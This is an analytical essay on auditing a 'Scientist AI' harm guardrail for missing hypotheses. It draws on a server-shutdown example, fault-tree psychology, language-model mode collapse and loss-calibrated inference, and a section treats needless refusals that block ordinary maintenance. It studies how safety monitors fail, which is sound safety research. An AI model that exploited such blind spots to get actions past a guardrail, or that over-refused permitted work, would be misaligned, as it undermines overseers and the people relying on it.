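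The *loss from omission* is the difference in expected value between the best decision and the one the guardrail makes, both calculated from the full set of hypotheses. Without Refrigeration, the guardrail estimates that accepting the action is worth about 0.84, so it accepts. On the full set, accepting is worth 1 − 3.35, or −2.35, and rejecting is worth zero, so the loss is 2.35. When the threshold is the one that maximizes expected value, as it is here, an omission that doesn't change the decision causes no loss. If the designers chose a stricter threshold, there may be some loss even when no hypothesis is missing, and the auditor should subtract it.

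The loss is an expected value, so a good outcome doesn't show that it was zero. There is a 96% chance that the server has nothing to do with refrigeration, in which case the company will probably save its 1 unit and notice nothing wrong.

Economists use a similar measure, the value of awareness, which Quiggin (2013) defines in *The value of information and the value of awareness* as the improvement in expected return when a decision-maker takes all possible states of the world into account. In his example there are two equally likely states, and the decision-maker knows about only one of them. Suppose first that there are 2 units of income to divide between the states, so that securing a unit in one means giving up a unit in the other. Putting everything on the known state yields 2 or nothing, an average of 1. Splitting the income evenly also yields 1, so awareness of the second state is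 worth nothing. Now suppose that the decision-maker can have 2 units in both states. Ignoring the second state still yields an average of 1, but providing for both yields 2, so awareness is worth 1. The overlooked state has a probability of 50% in both cases, but only in the second could the decision-maker have done better by taking it into account.

Treating all harms as equally severe is a simplification. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the classic formula requires the value of each outcome to stay the same whatever the probability of disease. A guardrail violates a similar condition if it counts both a late monthly report and a warehouse of spoiled medicines as "harm". The auditor should then multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability of harm it predicts and by the severity of that harm to calculate the loss. If the threshold applies only to the probability of harm, the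 guardrail may make a poor decision even when no hypothesis is missing.

How often estimates are too low doesn't measure the loss that results. In a simulation for their 2024 paper on harm bounds, Bengio and colleagues tested the worst-case rule with different values of α. With a large α, which keeps few theories, the estimate was at or above the true probability of harm more often than the theory guaranteed. But for actions with a true probability of 50%, it was usually too low. The good overall result came from less dangerous actions, where a low estimate would have mattered less.

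### Dangers with more than one hypothesis

An auditor who removes hypotheses one at a time can miss omissions that matter only in combination. Suppose the generator splits Refrigeration into two hypotheses with a weight of 2% each. In one, the server controls the warehouse's cooling. In the other, it sends the alarm that tells staff when the cooling has failed, and the cooling is already faulty. In both, switching off the server has an 80% chance of spoiling the medicines. If one hypothesis is missing, the estimate is still 1.8% and the guardrail rejects the action. If both are missing, the estimate falls to 0.16% and the guardrail accepts it. Each omission alone has a loss of zero, but the two together have a loss of 2.35.

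The effect is stronger when hypotheses are divided more finely. With the 40 cold-room versions of Refrigeration, the generator can miss any 29 and the guardrail still rejects the action. Missing a 30th lowers the estimate to 0.98%. A generator that misses versions at random will rarely miss that many, but one that doesn't connect the server with refrigeration will miss all 40, so it makes sense for an auditor to remove all the hypotheses about a shared hazard together.

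Drouin and colleagues give similar advice about reactors. A plant that loses grid power can restore power from the grid or from its own diesel generators, so they advise analysts to examine uncertainties about the two together. The combined effect may be greater than the sum of the separate effects. When uncertainties share a source, they advise analysts to change all the affected probabilities at once and rerun the whole model, because the separate importance scores cannot simply be added.

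The opposite problem arises when harm depends on two facts both being true. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the server controls the warehouse's cooling and, independently, a 20% chance that the standby cooler is broken. If both are true, switching off the server has an 80% chance of causing harm. Otherwise, the chance is 0.1%. The probability that both are true is 4%, so the full estimate of the chance of harm is 3.3%.

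Each fact is only a partial hypothesis and may not look dangerous on its own. If the generator proposes that the server controls the cooling, but nothing leads the estimator to lower the probability that the standby cooler will work, the predicted harm is 0.1%. If the generator has missed both facts, an auditor who adds either one alone will see no change and may conclude that it doesn't matter. The estimate rises to 3.3% only if the auditor adds both.

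A better estimator could make up for one of the gaps. If it has learned how often standby coolers are broken, it will put the probability of harm at about 16% given that the server controls the cooling, even if the standby cooler isn't mentioned. The averaged estimate is then the correct 3.3%. So whether a partial hypothesis is harm-flagging, and whether omitting it changes a decision, depends partly on what the estimator accounts for without being prompted.

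### Risks that add up

Some omissions change no single decision but matter over a series. For example, an omission might lower the estimated probability of harm for each of 100 similar actions from 0.9% to 0.1%. The guardrail accepts all 100 either way. If the risks are independent, the full estimates imply about a 60% chance of at least one harm, whereas the lower estimates imply about 10%.

That is not necessarily a mistake. With the same losses as before, each action has an expected value of 0.1, so the whole series is worth 10 if the losses add up. But the designers may also want to limit the total risk, particularly if the harm is irreversible. With a limit of 20%, a guardrail with the full set of hypotheses would stop the agent after 24 actions, while one with the omission would allow all 100. The omission then changes 76 decisions, which the auditor will find only by examining the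 series as a whole.

The risks may also share a cause. If nearly all of the 0.9% comes from one hypothesis that has a weight of 1% and predicts harm with 90% probability, that hypothesis is either true for all 100 actions or false for all 100. The probability of at least one harm is then only about 1%, but if the hypothesis is true, harm will happen repeatedly until someone intervenes.

A simulation shows that a guardrail can have this problem even when it omits no hypotheses. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues let an agent choose among ten options at each of up to 25 steps, and an episode ended in an explosion if the reward from a step was too high. One guardrail calculated the exact probability of an explosion from the true theory, but with a 10% threshold it still allowed many explosions. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives an overall risk of about 93%. The 2026 safety paper leaves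 open how to divide an overall limit among separate decisions.

The nuclear guidance also limits the total risk that analysts can leave out. They may omit part of a plant from a fire model if its estimated contribution to core damage is below one in ten million per year and its contribution to a large early release of radioactivity is below a tenth of that. But the omitted parts together should account for less than 5% of the core damage risk from fires inside the plant.

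### Refusals that do damage

Missing a harmless hypothesis can make a guardrail reject a useful action. If Refrigeration and Disconnected swap weights, the full estimate is 0.95% and the guardrail accepts. Without Backup, which predicts very little harm and has a quarter of the weight, the estimate rises to 1.2% and the guardrail rejects. The formula works in reverse. With a remaining estimate above the threshold, the full set would lead to acceptance if

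m ≥ (p_R − C) / (p_R − h_O)

Here that is 0.2 ÷ 1.0, or 20%, and Backup has 25%.

The loss is 0.05, because accepting the action was worth only 1 − 0.95. Forty-seven refusals like this would lose as much as one wrong acceptance without Refrigeration. With these values, and if refusing is safe, a needless refusal loses at most 1, while a wrong acceptance can lose up to 99. Needless refusals may be much more common, though, and a company may switch off a guardrail that keeps blocking ordinary maintenance.

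Errors can also cancel. If the generator misses both Backup and Refrigeration in this version of the example, the estimate is 0.14%, about a seventh of the correct figure, but the guardrail still accepts, as it should. The loss for this decision is zero, but that would be a poor reason to trust the generator with the next one.

Refusing has counted as safe so far, but in many medical decisions neither option is safe. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss patients who have had a blood clot. Anticoagulants lower the risk of another clot but can cause serious bleeding, so after the first few months the right choice depends on which risk is greater. An AI agent managing servers can face a similar choice. Suppose switching off a server has a 2% chance of causing harm and leaving it on appears to have a 0.1% chance. But the generator has missed a hypothesis, with a weight of 5%, that the server's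 battery is about to catch fire. If it is, leaving the server on has a 60% chance of causing harm, while switching it off still has a 2% chance.

Adding the battery hypothesis leaves the estimated risk of switching the server off at 2%. A guardrail that uses only this figure rejects the action with or without the hypothesis, so the omission doesn't change its decision. The mistake comes from the guardrail's rule, which ignores the risk of leaving the server on, about 3.1% when all the hypotheses are included. If switching off has a benefit of 1 and harm has a value of −100, the expected value is −1 for switching the server off and −3.1 for leaving it on, so refusing loses 2.1.

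The rule in the 2026 safety paper compares the odds of harm with and without the output. Without the battery hypothesis, switching off the server appears to multiply the odds by about 20, so a strict guardrail would reject it. With the hypothesis included, switching off the server lowers the odds, and the guardrail accepts. The omission now changes the decision, even though the missing hypothesis adds no information about the risk of the proposed action. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative option, and say that the threshold needs a separate analysis where it is not. In those cases, an auditor has to look for missing hypotheses about the consequences of refusing as well as accepting.

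## What people and language models leave out when they list risks

An audit for missing hypotheses is worthwhile only if generators miss important ones and the people relying on the generators don't notice. The evidence on both points comes from studies of people and existing language models. None of these studies tested a Scientist AI.

### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three had published in 1978, in which college students used a fault tree to judge why cars fail to start. One group saw a tree with branches for six named causes: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Two other groups saw trees with three of these branches removed. Every tree also had a branch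 for "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Pruned tree (29 students) | Full-tree figures, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 31.6% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
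| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | |

In the full tree, the three removed branches accounted for 39% of failures. Students who noticed the gap should have moved that 39% to "all other problems", bringing it to 46.8%, but they gave it 14%.

The last column, which is not from the paper, shows the four remaining figures scaled up proportionally to total 100%, as a guardrail's posterior weights are when a hypothesis is missing. The students' answers are within about a percentage point of these figures. The match is looser in the other pruned group, whose tree had no battery, fuel or engine branches. Those students gave "all other problems" 22.7%, compared with 16.7% from rescaling and 61.1% if they had fully accounted for the missing branches.

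Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, did better than the students but still gave "all other problems" far too small a share. With the same three branches missing as in the table, they gave it 21.5%, while the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. They moved about 41% of the missing branches' share to that category, compared with 16% for the students. The groups were small, with 13 and 16 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes a similar pattern in a later experiment, where people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely.

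A follow-up study by Slovic and his co-authors is the most relevant to guardrails. People who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures less likely overall than people who saw the full tree did. Omitting branches therefore lowered people's estimates of the total probability of failure, as well as distorting the share they assigned to each cause.

The 46.8% comes from students who saw the full tree, and seeing a branch named may have led them to overrate it. None of the "correct" figures in these experiments comes from records of real breakdowns. The experiments show that people hardly react to an omission, but not which group was closer to the truth.

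People may also have sensible reasons for not reacting when a fault tree leaves out causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which faults belong under "other" (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main ones (credibility). Such trust would be a particular problem for a company whose staff review a guardrail's list of hypotheses, because a long and well-written list gives them a reason to believe it is complete.

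The number of branches may also affect people's estimates. People who know little about a question tend to start by giving each listed possibility an equal share, so their answers depend on how the question divides the possibilities. For example, they may start from one in two when asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, but from one in seven when asked which day will be hottest. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four parts of a 2003 study of this effect with 603 Americans. They mostly confirmed it, though the effects were weaker and two of the tests gave no consistent support. The full fault tree had seven branches and each pruned tree had four, so an equal share rises from 14% to 25%. Some of the small increase in "all other problems" may therefore have come from having fewer branches, not from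 people noticing that some were missing.

### Spelling out a danger

If people overlook what a list leaves out, naming the missing items should make them seem more probable, as Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) predicts. According to the theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so they may give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Listing specific ways an event could happen, which psychologists call *unpacking*, raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternatives lowers it. For example, someone might give a low probability that switching off a server will cause harm, and a higher one that it will spoil medicines, delay the payroll or cause some other harm, although both descriptions cover the same events.

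Later experiments found that the effect can disappear or reverse. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that spelling out typical examples of an event didn't change its judged probability, while spelling out atypical ones lowered it. Six studies in Redden and Frederick's *Unpacking Unpacking* (2011) found that unpacking often made an event seem less likely, especially when the details were already easy to bring to mind. Extra detail makes a description harder to take in, and people seem to treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. An auditor who describes an unusual route to disaster in detail therefore can't count on a human reviewer to take it more seriously.

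Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, offer an explanation for both directions. They point out that people often come close to the Bayesian answer when someone supplies the hypotheses, but make systematic errors when they have to generate their own. Their example is Johannes Kepler, who spent years trying to fit planetary motion to circles and ovals before he tried an ellipse.

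In the model, a person starts from a hypothesis that the question suggests and then considers a similar one. The person moves to the new hypothesis if it is more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new hypothesis's probability divided by the current one's. The person judges the probability of each hypothesis by the share of steps spent on it. These shares match the posterior weights if the number of steps is unlimited, but depend heavily on the starting point if there are few steps.

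In the server example, someone who starts at Unused, with a weight of 60%, and then thinks of Refrigeration, with 4%, would move to it only one time in 15. Because each step goes to a similar hypothesis, Refrigeration may never come up, and the person would then give it a probability of zero. A typical example in the question leads people to other probable hypotheses, while an atypical one makes them use some of their few steps on improbable ones.

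In experiments, Dasgupta and colleagues confirmed that unpacking can raise or lower judged probability in the same set-up, depending on how typical the examples are. They only partly confirmed the model's predictions about time pressure and mental load.

The split between generating and evaluating hypotheses resembles the split between a Scientist AI's generator and its estimator. But the model describes people with limited time and memory, who search in small steps from the starting point the question gives them. A theory generator doesn't have to search that way.

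### Engineers and the accident record

Engineers use hazard and operability studies, or HAZOPs, so that they don't have to rely on memory alone. A team goes through a plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each intended condition. For coolant flow, "no" and "reverse" make the team consider what happens if the coolant stops or flows backwards. To measure how complete the study is, you need a separate list of hazards that the team has not seen. Past accidents can supply such a list, but it will include only hazards that have already done damage, so a team could score well against it and still miss a new one.

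Some of the worst omissions concern connections between parts. Slovic and his co-authors describe the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the electrical cables for several safety systems ran close together. A single fire there damaged all five emergency core cooling systems, which were supposed to be independent. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. A long, accurate list of the ways each part can fail on its own can miss both of these failures.

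Experts can also be too confident in the ranges they give. In one study that Slovic and his co-authors cite, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. If each range had really had a 50% chance and the errors had been independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been one in 128. The engineers probably shared some assumptions, in which case asking seven of them was less of a check than it seemed.

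The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a reactor had about a one in 20,000 chance per year of a core melt, in which its fuel overheats and melts. In 1978 a review committee concluded that the study's error bands were too narrow, though it could not say by how much, and cited inadequate data and poor statistics among its reasons. That finding doesn't show that the central estimate was too low.

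Power reactors around the world have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one core melt. Three major accidents have involved melted cores, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If accidents are independent and the expected number is one, the chance of three or more is about 8%. But the study analysed American reactors, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents, and the chance of two or more is about 26%.

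Even after half a century, then, the record is only weak evidence that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors. It also can't show whether analysts missed a cause or considered it and underrated it. At Three Mile Island, poor training and control room design led operators to misdiagnose the reactor's problems repeatedly. The total would have been too low whether an analyst left out that kind of confusion or gave it too low a probability.

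### Why training can drop a hypothesis

A trained generator can lose hypotheses for a mathematical reason. Many training methods minimize the *reverse KL divergence*, which measures how far the generator's distribution, q, is from a target distribution, p. For a theory generator, the target is the posterior:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(hypothesis) × log[q(hypothesis) / p(hypothesis)]

Each term is multiplied by q, so a hypothesis that the generator never proposes adds nothing to the sum, however probable it is. The only penalty comes from the other hypotheses having to take up its share of the probability. If they stay in the right proportions to each other, the penalty for a missing probability mass of m is log[1 / (1 − m)].

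The formula for the training objective does not include predicted harm. For the server, the penalty is 0.42 bits for missing Backup and 0.06 bits for missing Refrigeration. The penalty for missing Backup is therefore seven times larger, although only missing Refrigeration makes the guardrail accept the action.

Swapping p and q gives the forward KL divergence, which is infinite if the generator gives zero probability to anything the target includes. Ordinary training on examples minimizes this divergence, but a theory generator has no examples from the posterior to train on.

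Reverse KL reaches zero only when q and p are the same, so minimizing it doesn't in itself require a generator to drop any hypotheses. But when the network can't represent the whole target, fitting one *mode*, a cluster of good hypotheses, may give a lower divergence than covering two modes and spreading probability over poor hypotheses as well. A generator that learns only from its own proposals also gets no feedback about a mode it has stopped sampling. A common form of reinforcement learning for language models, which rewards good answers and penalizes drift from the original model, also minimizes a reverse KL divergence.

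GFlowNets were meant to reduce this problem. A reinforcement learner that maximizes its score can settle on one high-scoring answer. A GFlowNet instead learns to produce each answer with probability proportional to its score, so the second-best explanation should keep appearing. It can also learn from candidates it did not propose, but finding the regions that contain good candidates is still a challenge.

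Even a perfect sampler of this kind would often miss improbable dangers. In 50 independent draws from the posterior, it would miss Refrigeration about 13% of the time. It would miss a hypothesis with a weight of one in a thousand about 95% of the time, and leaving out even that small a weight can change a decision close to the threshold. If the guardrail averaged predicted harm over the draws, its estimates would be right on average across many runs, but most would be too low because they missed the rare danger.

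### Narrow answers from language models

Language models often repeat themselves when a question has many good answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured how similar the answers were using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. With a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61% of answer pairs from the same model still had a similarity above 0.8.

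Two answers can have a similarity above 0.8 and still express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that this was true of between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Answers to one request share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity even when their ideas differ. The original paper's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after allowing for this. Neither paper compares the models with people answering the same requests, so it is unclear whether people's answers would be more varied.

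An auditor who finds a hypothesis missing from a model's repeated samples should not conclude that the model is incapable of proposing it. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had another language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Most of the other 36 comparisons were rare, and 26 of them appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. The models could produce the rarer ideas but hardly ever gave one as their only answer.

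In Verbalized Sampling, the model is also asked for several answers at once, with a probability for each, and one is then drawn from the list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes much of the narrowness in models' answers to *typicality bias*. Models learn to produce familiar text because the people who rate answers during training prefer it. If raters also prefer familiar hazards, a model trained on their ratings may learn to leave out the unusual ones.

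Verbalized Sampling doesn't seem to beat a plain request for all the answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two on a set of simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. With up to 1,000, it reached 94.1% and 92.0%. Current models are far ahead of GPT-4o and may do better, but raising the limit tenfold added only 1.3 points to its coverage with the plain request. For a guardrail, the hypotheses still missing may include the dangerous one.

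Narrow sampling also worries researchers who want models to make discoveries. *PRISM* (2026) argues that repeated samples follow the same paths, which makes rare but better outputs harder to find. According to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), automated research agents benefit from exploring more widely, and mode collapse reduces that exploration. A model looking for a proof can miss most of the possible approaches and still succeed, because it needs only one that works, but missing a single danger in a hazard analysis can lead to the wrong decision.

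For the same reason, tests with metaphors and mottos are weak evidence of how often a language model would miss a serious hazard. In a more direct test, researchers would describe a real system to the model, compare its list of hazards with those that specialists had found independently, and check how each omission changes the harm estimate.

How much of this applies to a Scientist AI depends on which version LawZero builds. The evidence on narrow answers applies directly to the short-term plan, which relies on a fine-tuned language model. A generator trained from scratch to sample from the posterior would not learn from raters' preferences in the same way, but it could still drop some of the posterior's modes or fail to find them.

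Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may not provide real diversity if they share training data and alignment methods. An auditor who asks a second language model what the first one missed may therefore get much the same list. For the server, the warehouse's maintenance records or the technician who installed the cooling system could be a better source.

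## The argument for weighting an audit by its effect on decisions

Generators miss hypotheses, and an auditor has time to look for only some of the missing ones. A decision-weighted audit counts each possible omission by its loss, meaning how much worse it would make the guardrail's decisions. The case for this approach has four premises:

1. No audit can check every hypothesis.
2. Omissions differ greatly in their effect on decisions.
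3. An auditor can predict those effects well enough to guide the work.
4. An audit guided by such predictions prevents more expected harm than one that treats all omissions alike.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, but statisticians have tested something close to the second premise.

The first premise is that an audit cannot check every hypothesis. Checking every hypothesis that fits into 100 bits would take about 40 trillion years at a billion per second. Even the sensible hypotheses are too many to check, because they can be combined. A thousand partial hypotheses about a company's servers form almost 500,000 pairs, and some dangers appear only when an auditor combines two facts.

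### Approximating a posterior for a decision

In textbook Bayesian decision-making, you first compute the posterior and then choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The posterior doesn't depend on the losses, so you can use the same one for every decision. In *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011) point out that this separation can fail when the posterior is an approximation. They propose *loss-calibrated inference*, which adapts the approximation to the decision it will inform.

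They judge an approximation q of a posterior p by the extra loss that comes from acting on it:

d(p, q) = R_p(h_q) − R_p(h_p)

Here h_q is the best action according to q, h_p is the best action according to p, and R_p is the expected loss calculated from p. The loss from omission is the same quantity when the approximation is an incomplete list of hypotheses.

In their example, an operator must decide whether to shut down a nuclear power plant without knowing its exact temperature. Shutting down has a moderate cost, but leaving the plant on above a critical temperature causes a meltdown. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one around the critical level, and the operator approximates it with a single bell curve. Minimizing the reverse KL divergence puts the curve on the large peak and ignores the small one. Minimizing the forward KL divergence gives a wider curve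 that still underestimates the chance of overheating, so the operator wrongly keeps the plant on. The curve that minimizes d misses some features of the posterior but leads the operator to shut the plant down.

*Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (Plummer, 2026) gives an example in which the target distribution covers four quantities in two pairs, with a correlation of 0.70 in the first pair and 0.35 in the second. One approximation keeps only the first correlation, and another keeps only the second. By reverse KL divergence, the first approximation is more than eight times closer to the target (0.0743 against 0.6241). But for a decision that depends on the second pair, the first approximation causes a loss of 0.1225 and the second causes none.

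Minimizing d directly is impractical, because it requires the posterior that nobody can compute. Lacoste-Julien and his co-authors therefore maximize a lower bound on expected utility:

log ∫ p(θ | data) U(θ, h) dθ ≥ −KL(q ‖ p) + ∫ q(θ) log U(θ, h) dθ

U(θ, h) is the utility of decision h when the unknown quantity is θ. It has to be positive, so it is defined as a large constant minus the loss. The first term on the right penalizes q for differing from the posterior. Apart from a constant, it is the usual objective of *variational inference*, which fits a simple distribution to a complicated one. The second term is the expected log-utility of the decision. The bound holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The algorithm improves q for a fixed decision, then improves the decision for a fixed q, and repeats until the decision stops changing.

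### What the experiments measured

The gains from loss calibration have mostly been small. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested their method on 100 synthetic datasets, each with 15 training points in two classes. They scored decisions from 0 (always optimal) to 1 (always the opposite of optimal). When the loss for a false positive was about a fifth of the loss for a false negative, calibration improved the score from 0.0099 to 0.0084. When it was a twentieth, the score hardly changed, from 0.1891 to 0.1890. *Expectation propagation*, a general method that ignores the losses, scored 0.0011 in the first case and 0.0033 in the second. In these tests, a better approximation of the whole posterior helped far more than calibration did.

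*Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* extended the method to decisions with a continuous range of options, such as predicting a number. Calibration reduced the average loss by 1% on a small textbook dataset about eight schools, and by 1% to 4% on data about which artists Last.fm users listen to. Ordinary variational inference was roughly ten times faster in the Last.fm test.

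Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, combined loss calibration with expectation propagation, the stronger general method. In their version of the reactor problem, only the new method led to a shutdown, while loss-calibrated variational inference and both uncalibrated methods left the reactor running. But on simulated classification tasks, no calibrated method differed significantly from its uncalibrated counterpart after correction for multiple comparisons. Morais and Pillow describe the gains in earlier work as "situational, modest".

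Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, left the posterior alone and trained a second network to correct the predictions. On synthetic data, the average loss fell from 0.019 to 0.016 in the best case, a smaller change than the variation between repeats. When they gave random labels to between 30% and 70% of the training images in two standard datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correction helped slightly at low levels of corruption and more at moderate ones, but every method did badly at high levels. On CamVid, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, the correction improved the labelling of pedestrians, cyclists and cars, the classes the loss function favoured. It also improved the average over all 12 classes.

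The average can hide where the improvement happens. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, trained models to forecast wind speed for an operator who has to promise a certain amount of power in advance. Turbines shut down for safety in very strong winds, and the operator pays the largest penalty for failing to foresee a shutdown. Such winds make up only about 5% of the observations, so ordinary training gives them little weight. They gave 90% of the weight in training to the cost of decisions and the rest to general accuracy. In strong winds, the cost of decisions fell by 11% and general accuracy improved by 12%, but the average cost over all wind speeds hardly changed. A second type of model improved consistently in strong winds only when the penalty was largest. In a similar test with frost, which occurred in a quarter of the observations,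 average costs stayed mostly flat.

Two simulations also give mixed evidence. *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (2026) combined recommendations from several sites about which of four experiments to run. When some experiments were rarely the best choice but missing them led to large losses, picking the most probable experiment lost the most information on average. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) compared four approximations in 1,000 simulations of a system that could choose to defer. With a single best estimate, deferring was never the best choice, but the three approximations that kept some uncertainty led to fairly similar decisions.

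These results best support the second premise when a danger is rare and severe. You would expect small average gains if most errors leave decisions unchanged, but such small gains also mean that calibration may not be worth the effort on ordinary problems.

### Where the analogy stops

Loss-calibrated methods redistribute probability among possibilities that a model already includes. The operator's model covers every temperature, including those above the critical level, but it describes only temperature, so calibration would not add a faulty valve to it. The methods therefore support the claim that some gaps matter more than others, but they don't provide a way to find a hypothesis that nobody has named.

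Plummer defines the distance to decision failure as the smallest change to an approximation, measured by KL divergence, that would make its decision unacceptable. This measure can mislead because a change with a finite divergence cannot give weight to a hypothesis that had none. Suppose Refrigeration is missing from the server example. None of the other four hypotheses predicts more than 0.4% harm, so no reweighting of them can push the estimate above the 1% threshold. The distance to a rejection is then infinite, so the wrong decision looks perfectly robust.

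The alternating algorithm can also reduce the weight on hypotheses that predict harm. When it adjusts q for a fixed decision, it gives more weight to hypotheses under which that decision does well. Suppose it starts from acceptance, which lets the agent switch off the server. With the values from the earlier example, and 80 added to each to make them positive, accepting is worth about 81 under every hypothesis except Refrigeration, where it is worth 1. Weighting the posterior by these utilities cuts Refrigeration from 4% to about 0.05%. Accepting still scores best under the new weights, so the algorithm stops at the wrong decision. If it starts from rejection, it correctly stays there. Adding 1,000 instead of 80 avoids this error, but a larger constant also weakens the calibration.

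This calculation is not from the 2011 paper, but it shows why an audit should do the reverse and look for hypotheses under which the planned decision does badly. The audit should not let that preference change the hypotheses' probabilities. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) distinguishes a belief posterior, which gives the probability of something given the data, from a decision posterior, which is a randomized rule for choosing what to do. A guardrail needs a belief posterior. An auditor can search harder for dangerous hypotheses and still let the estimator weigh them in the ordinary way. *Cost-aware simulation-based inference* (2024) uses a similar separation to save computing time. Its method draws more samples where simulations run faster, then reweights them so that they still represent the original posterior.

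### Predicting the effect of an unnamed hypothesis

The third premise can look circular because an auditor seems to need a list of the missing hypotheses to rank them by the harm they predict, and any hypothesis on that list would no longer be missing.

But an auditor can rank places to look without knowing what is there, and one way is by how close the guardrail's estimate is to the decision threshold. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows that differences a classifier does not capture are more likely to cause a loss when its probability is near the threshold. The same is true of a guardrail, because less missing weight is needed to change the decision when the estimate is close to the threshold.

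The auditor has to consider what the action can affect and whether anyone can undo it, as well as how close the estimate is to the threshold. Without Refrigeration, the estimate is only 0.16%, too far from the threshold to draw attention. An auditor who doesn't know about the medicine warehouse can still see that switching off a server affects whatever is connected to it, and asking what is connected may lead them to the cooling system.

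These predictions need not be very accurate. Suppose an auditor has time for 50 of 1,000 possible checks, and every decision-changing omission causes the same loss. Fifty of the 1,000 checks each have a 10% chance of revealing such an omission, and the other 950 each have a 0.1% chance. On average, 50 checks chosen at random would reveal about 0.3 omissions, while the best 50 would reveal 5. An auditor whose 50 checks include only 15 of the best would still find about 1.5, five times as many as with a random choice.

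The numbers are invented, and the advantage would disappear if every check had the same chance of success. The fourth premise still follows from the second and third, as long as choosing the checks doesn't take too much time. But predictions could be worse than chance. If the auditor picks 50 checks from the unproductive group, the expected number of findings falls to 0.05.

Predictions can improve as findings come in, but only if some of the information comes from outside the system under audit. An auditor who relies on the generator's estimates of danger could repeat the algorithm's mistake with the server. The generator identifies no danger in switching the server off, so the auditor looks elsewhere and never finds the missing hypothesis. A cable inventory could give the auditor an independent reason to examine the server.

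### Searching where danger is expected

Auditors' expectations may be wrong in the same way as the generator's. People who learn about risks from experience tend to act as though rare events were less likely than they are, according to research described in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025). An auditor who has reviewed hundreds of harmless server shutdowns may therefore give the next one too little attention.

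A directed audit can seem to confirm what the auditor already believed. Suppose omissions about data loss and physical damage are equally common. If the auditor makes 90 checks for data loss and 10 for physical damage, about nine in ten findings will concern data loss. Comparing findings per check would correct this impression, but ten checks may be too few to find anything.

The answer to this objection is to use different auditors and sources, and to make some checks that don't depend on anyone's expectations.

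### Remote catastrophes

If an audit weights hypotheses by severity as well as probability, far-fetched stories can dominate it. The refrigeration hypothesis adds 3.2 units to the expected loss from switching off the server (4% × 80% × 100). A story in which switching it off eventually destroys civilization would add 1,000 units if it had a posterior weight of one in a trillion and a loss of 10¹⁵ units, and would outrank every ordinary hazard.

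A simplicity prior doesn't solve the problem. It makes a story about a trillion times less probable if describing it takes forty extra bits, but a few extra bits may be enough to make the imagined loss a million times larger.

The objection has little force against a guardrail whose threshold applies only to the probability of harm, because a story with a weight of one in a trillion can hardly move the estimate. If the threshold also depends on severity, the auditor could cap the severity. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* uses a cap for a different reason, which is that one enormous loss makes the constant in the utility formula so large that the calibration has almost no effect. It replaces the maximum loss with a percentile of the losses seen in practice, and percentiles from the 50th to the 95th worked well.

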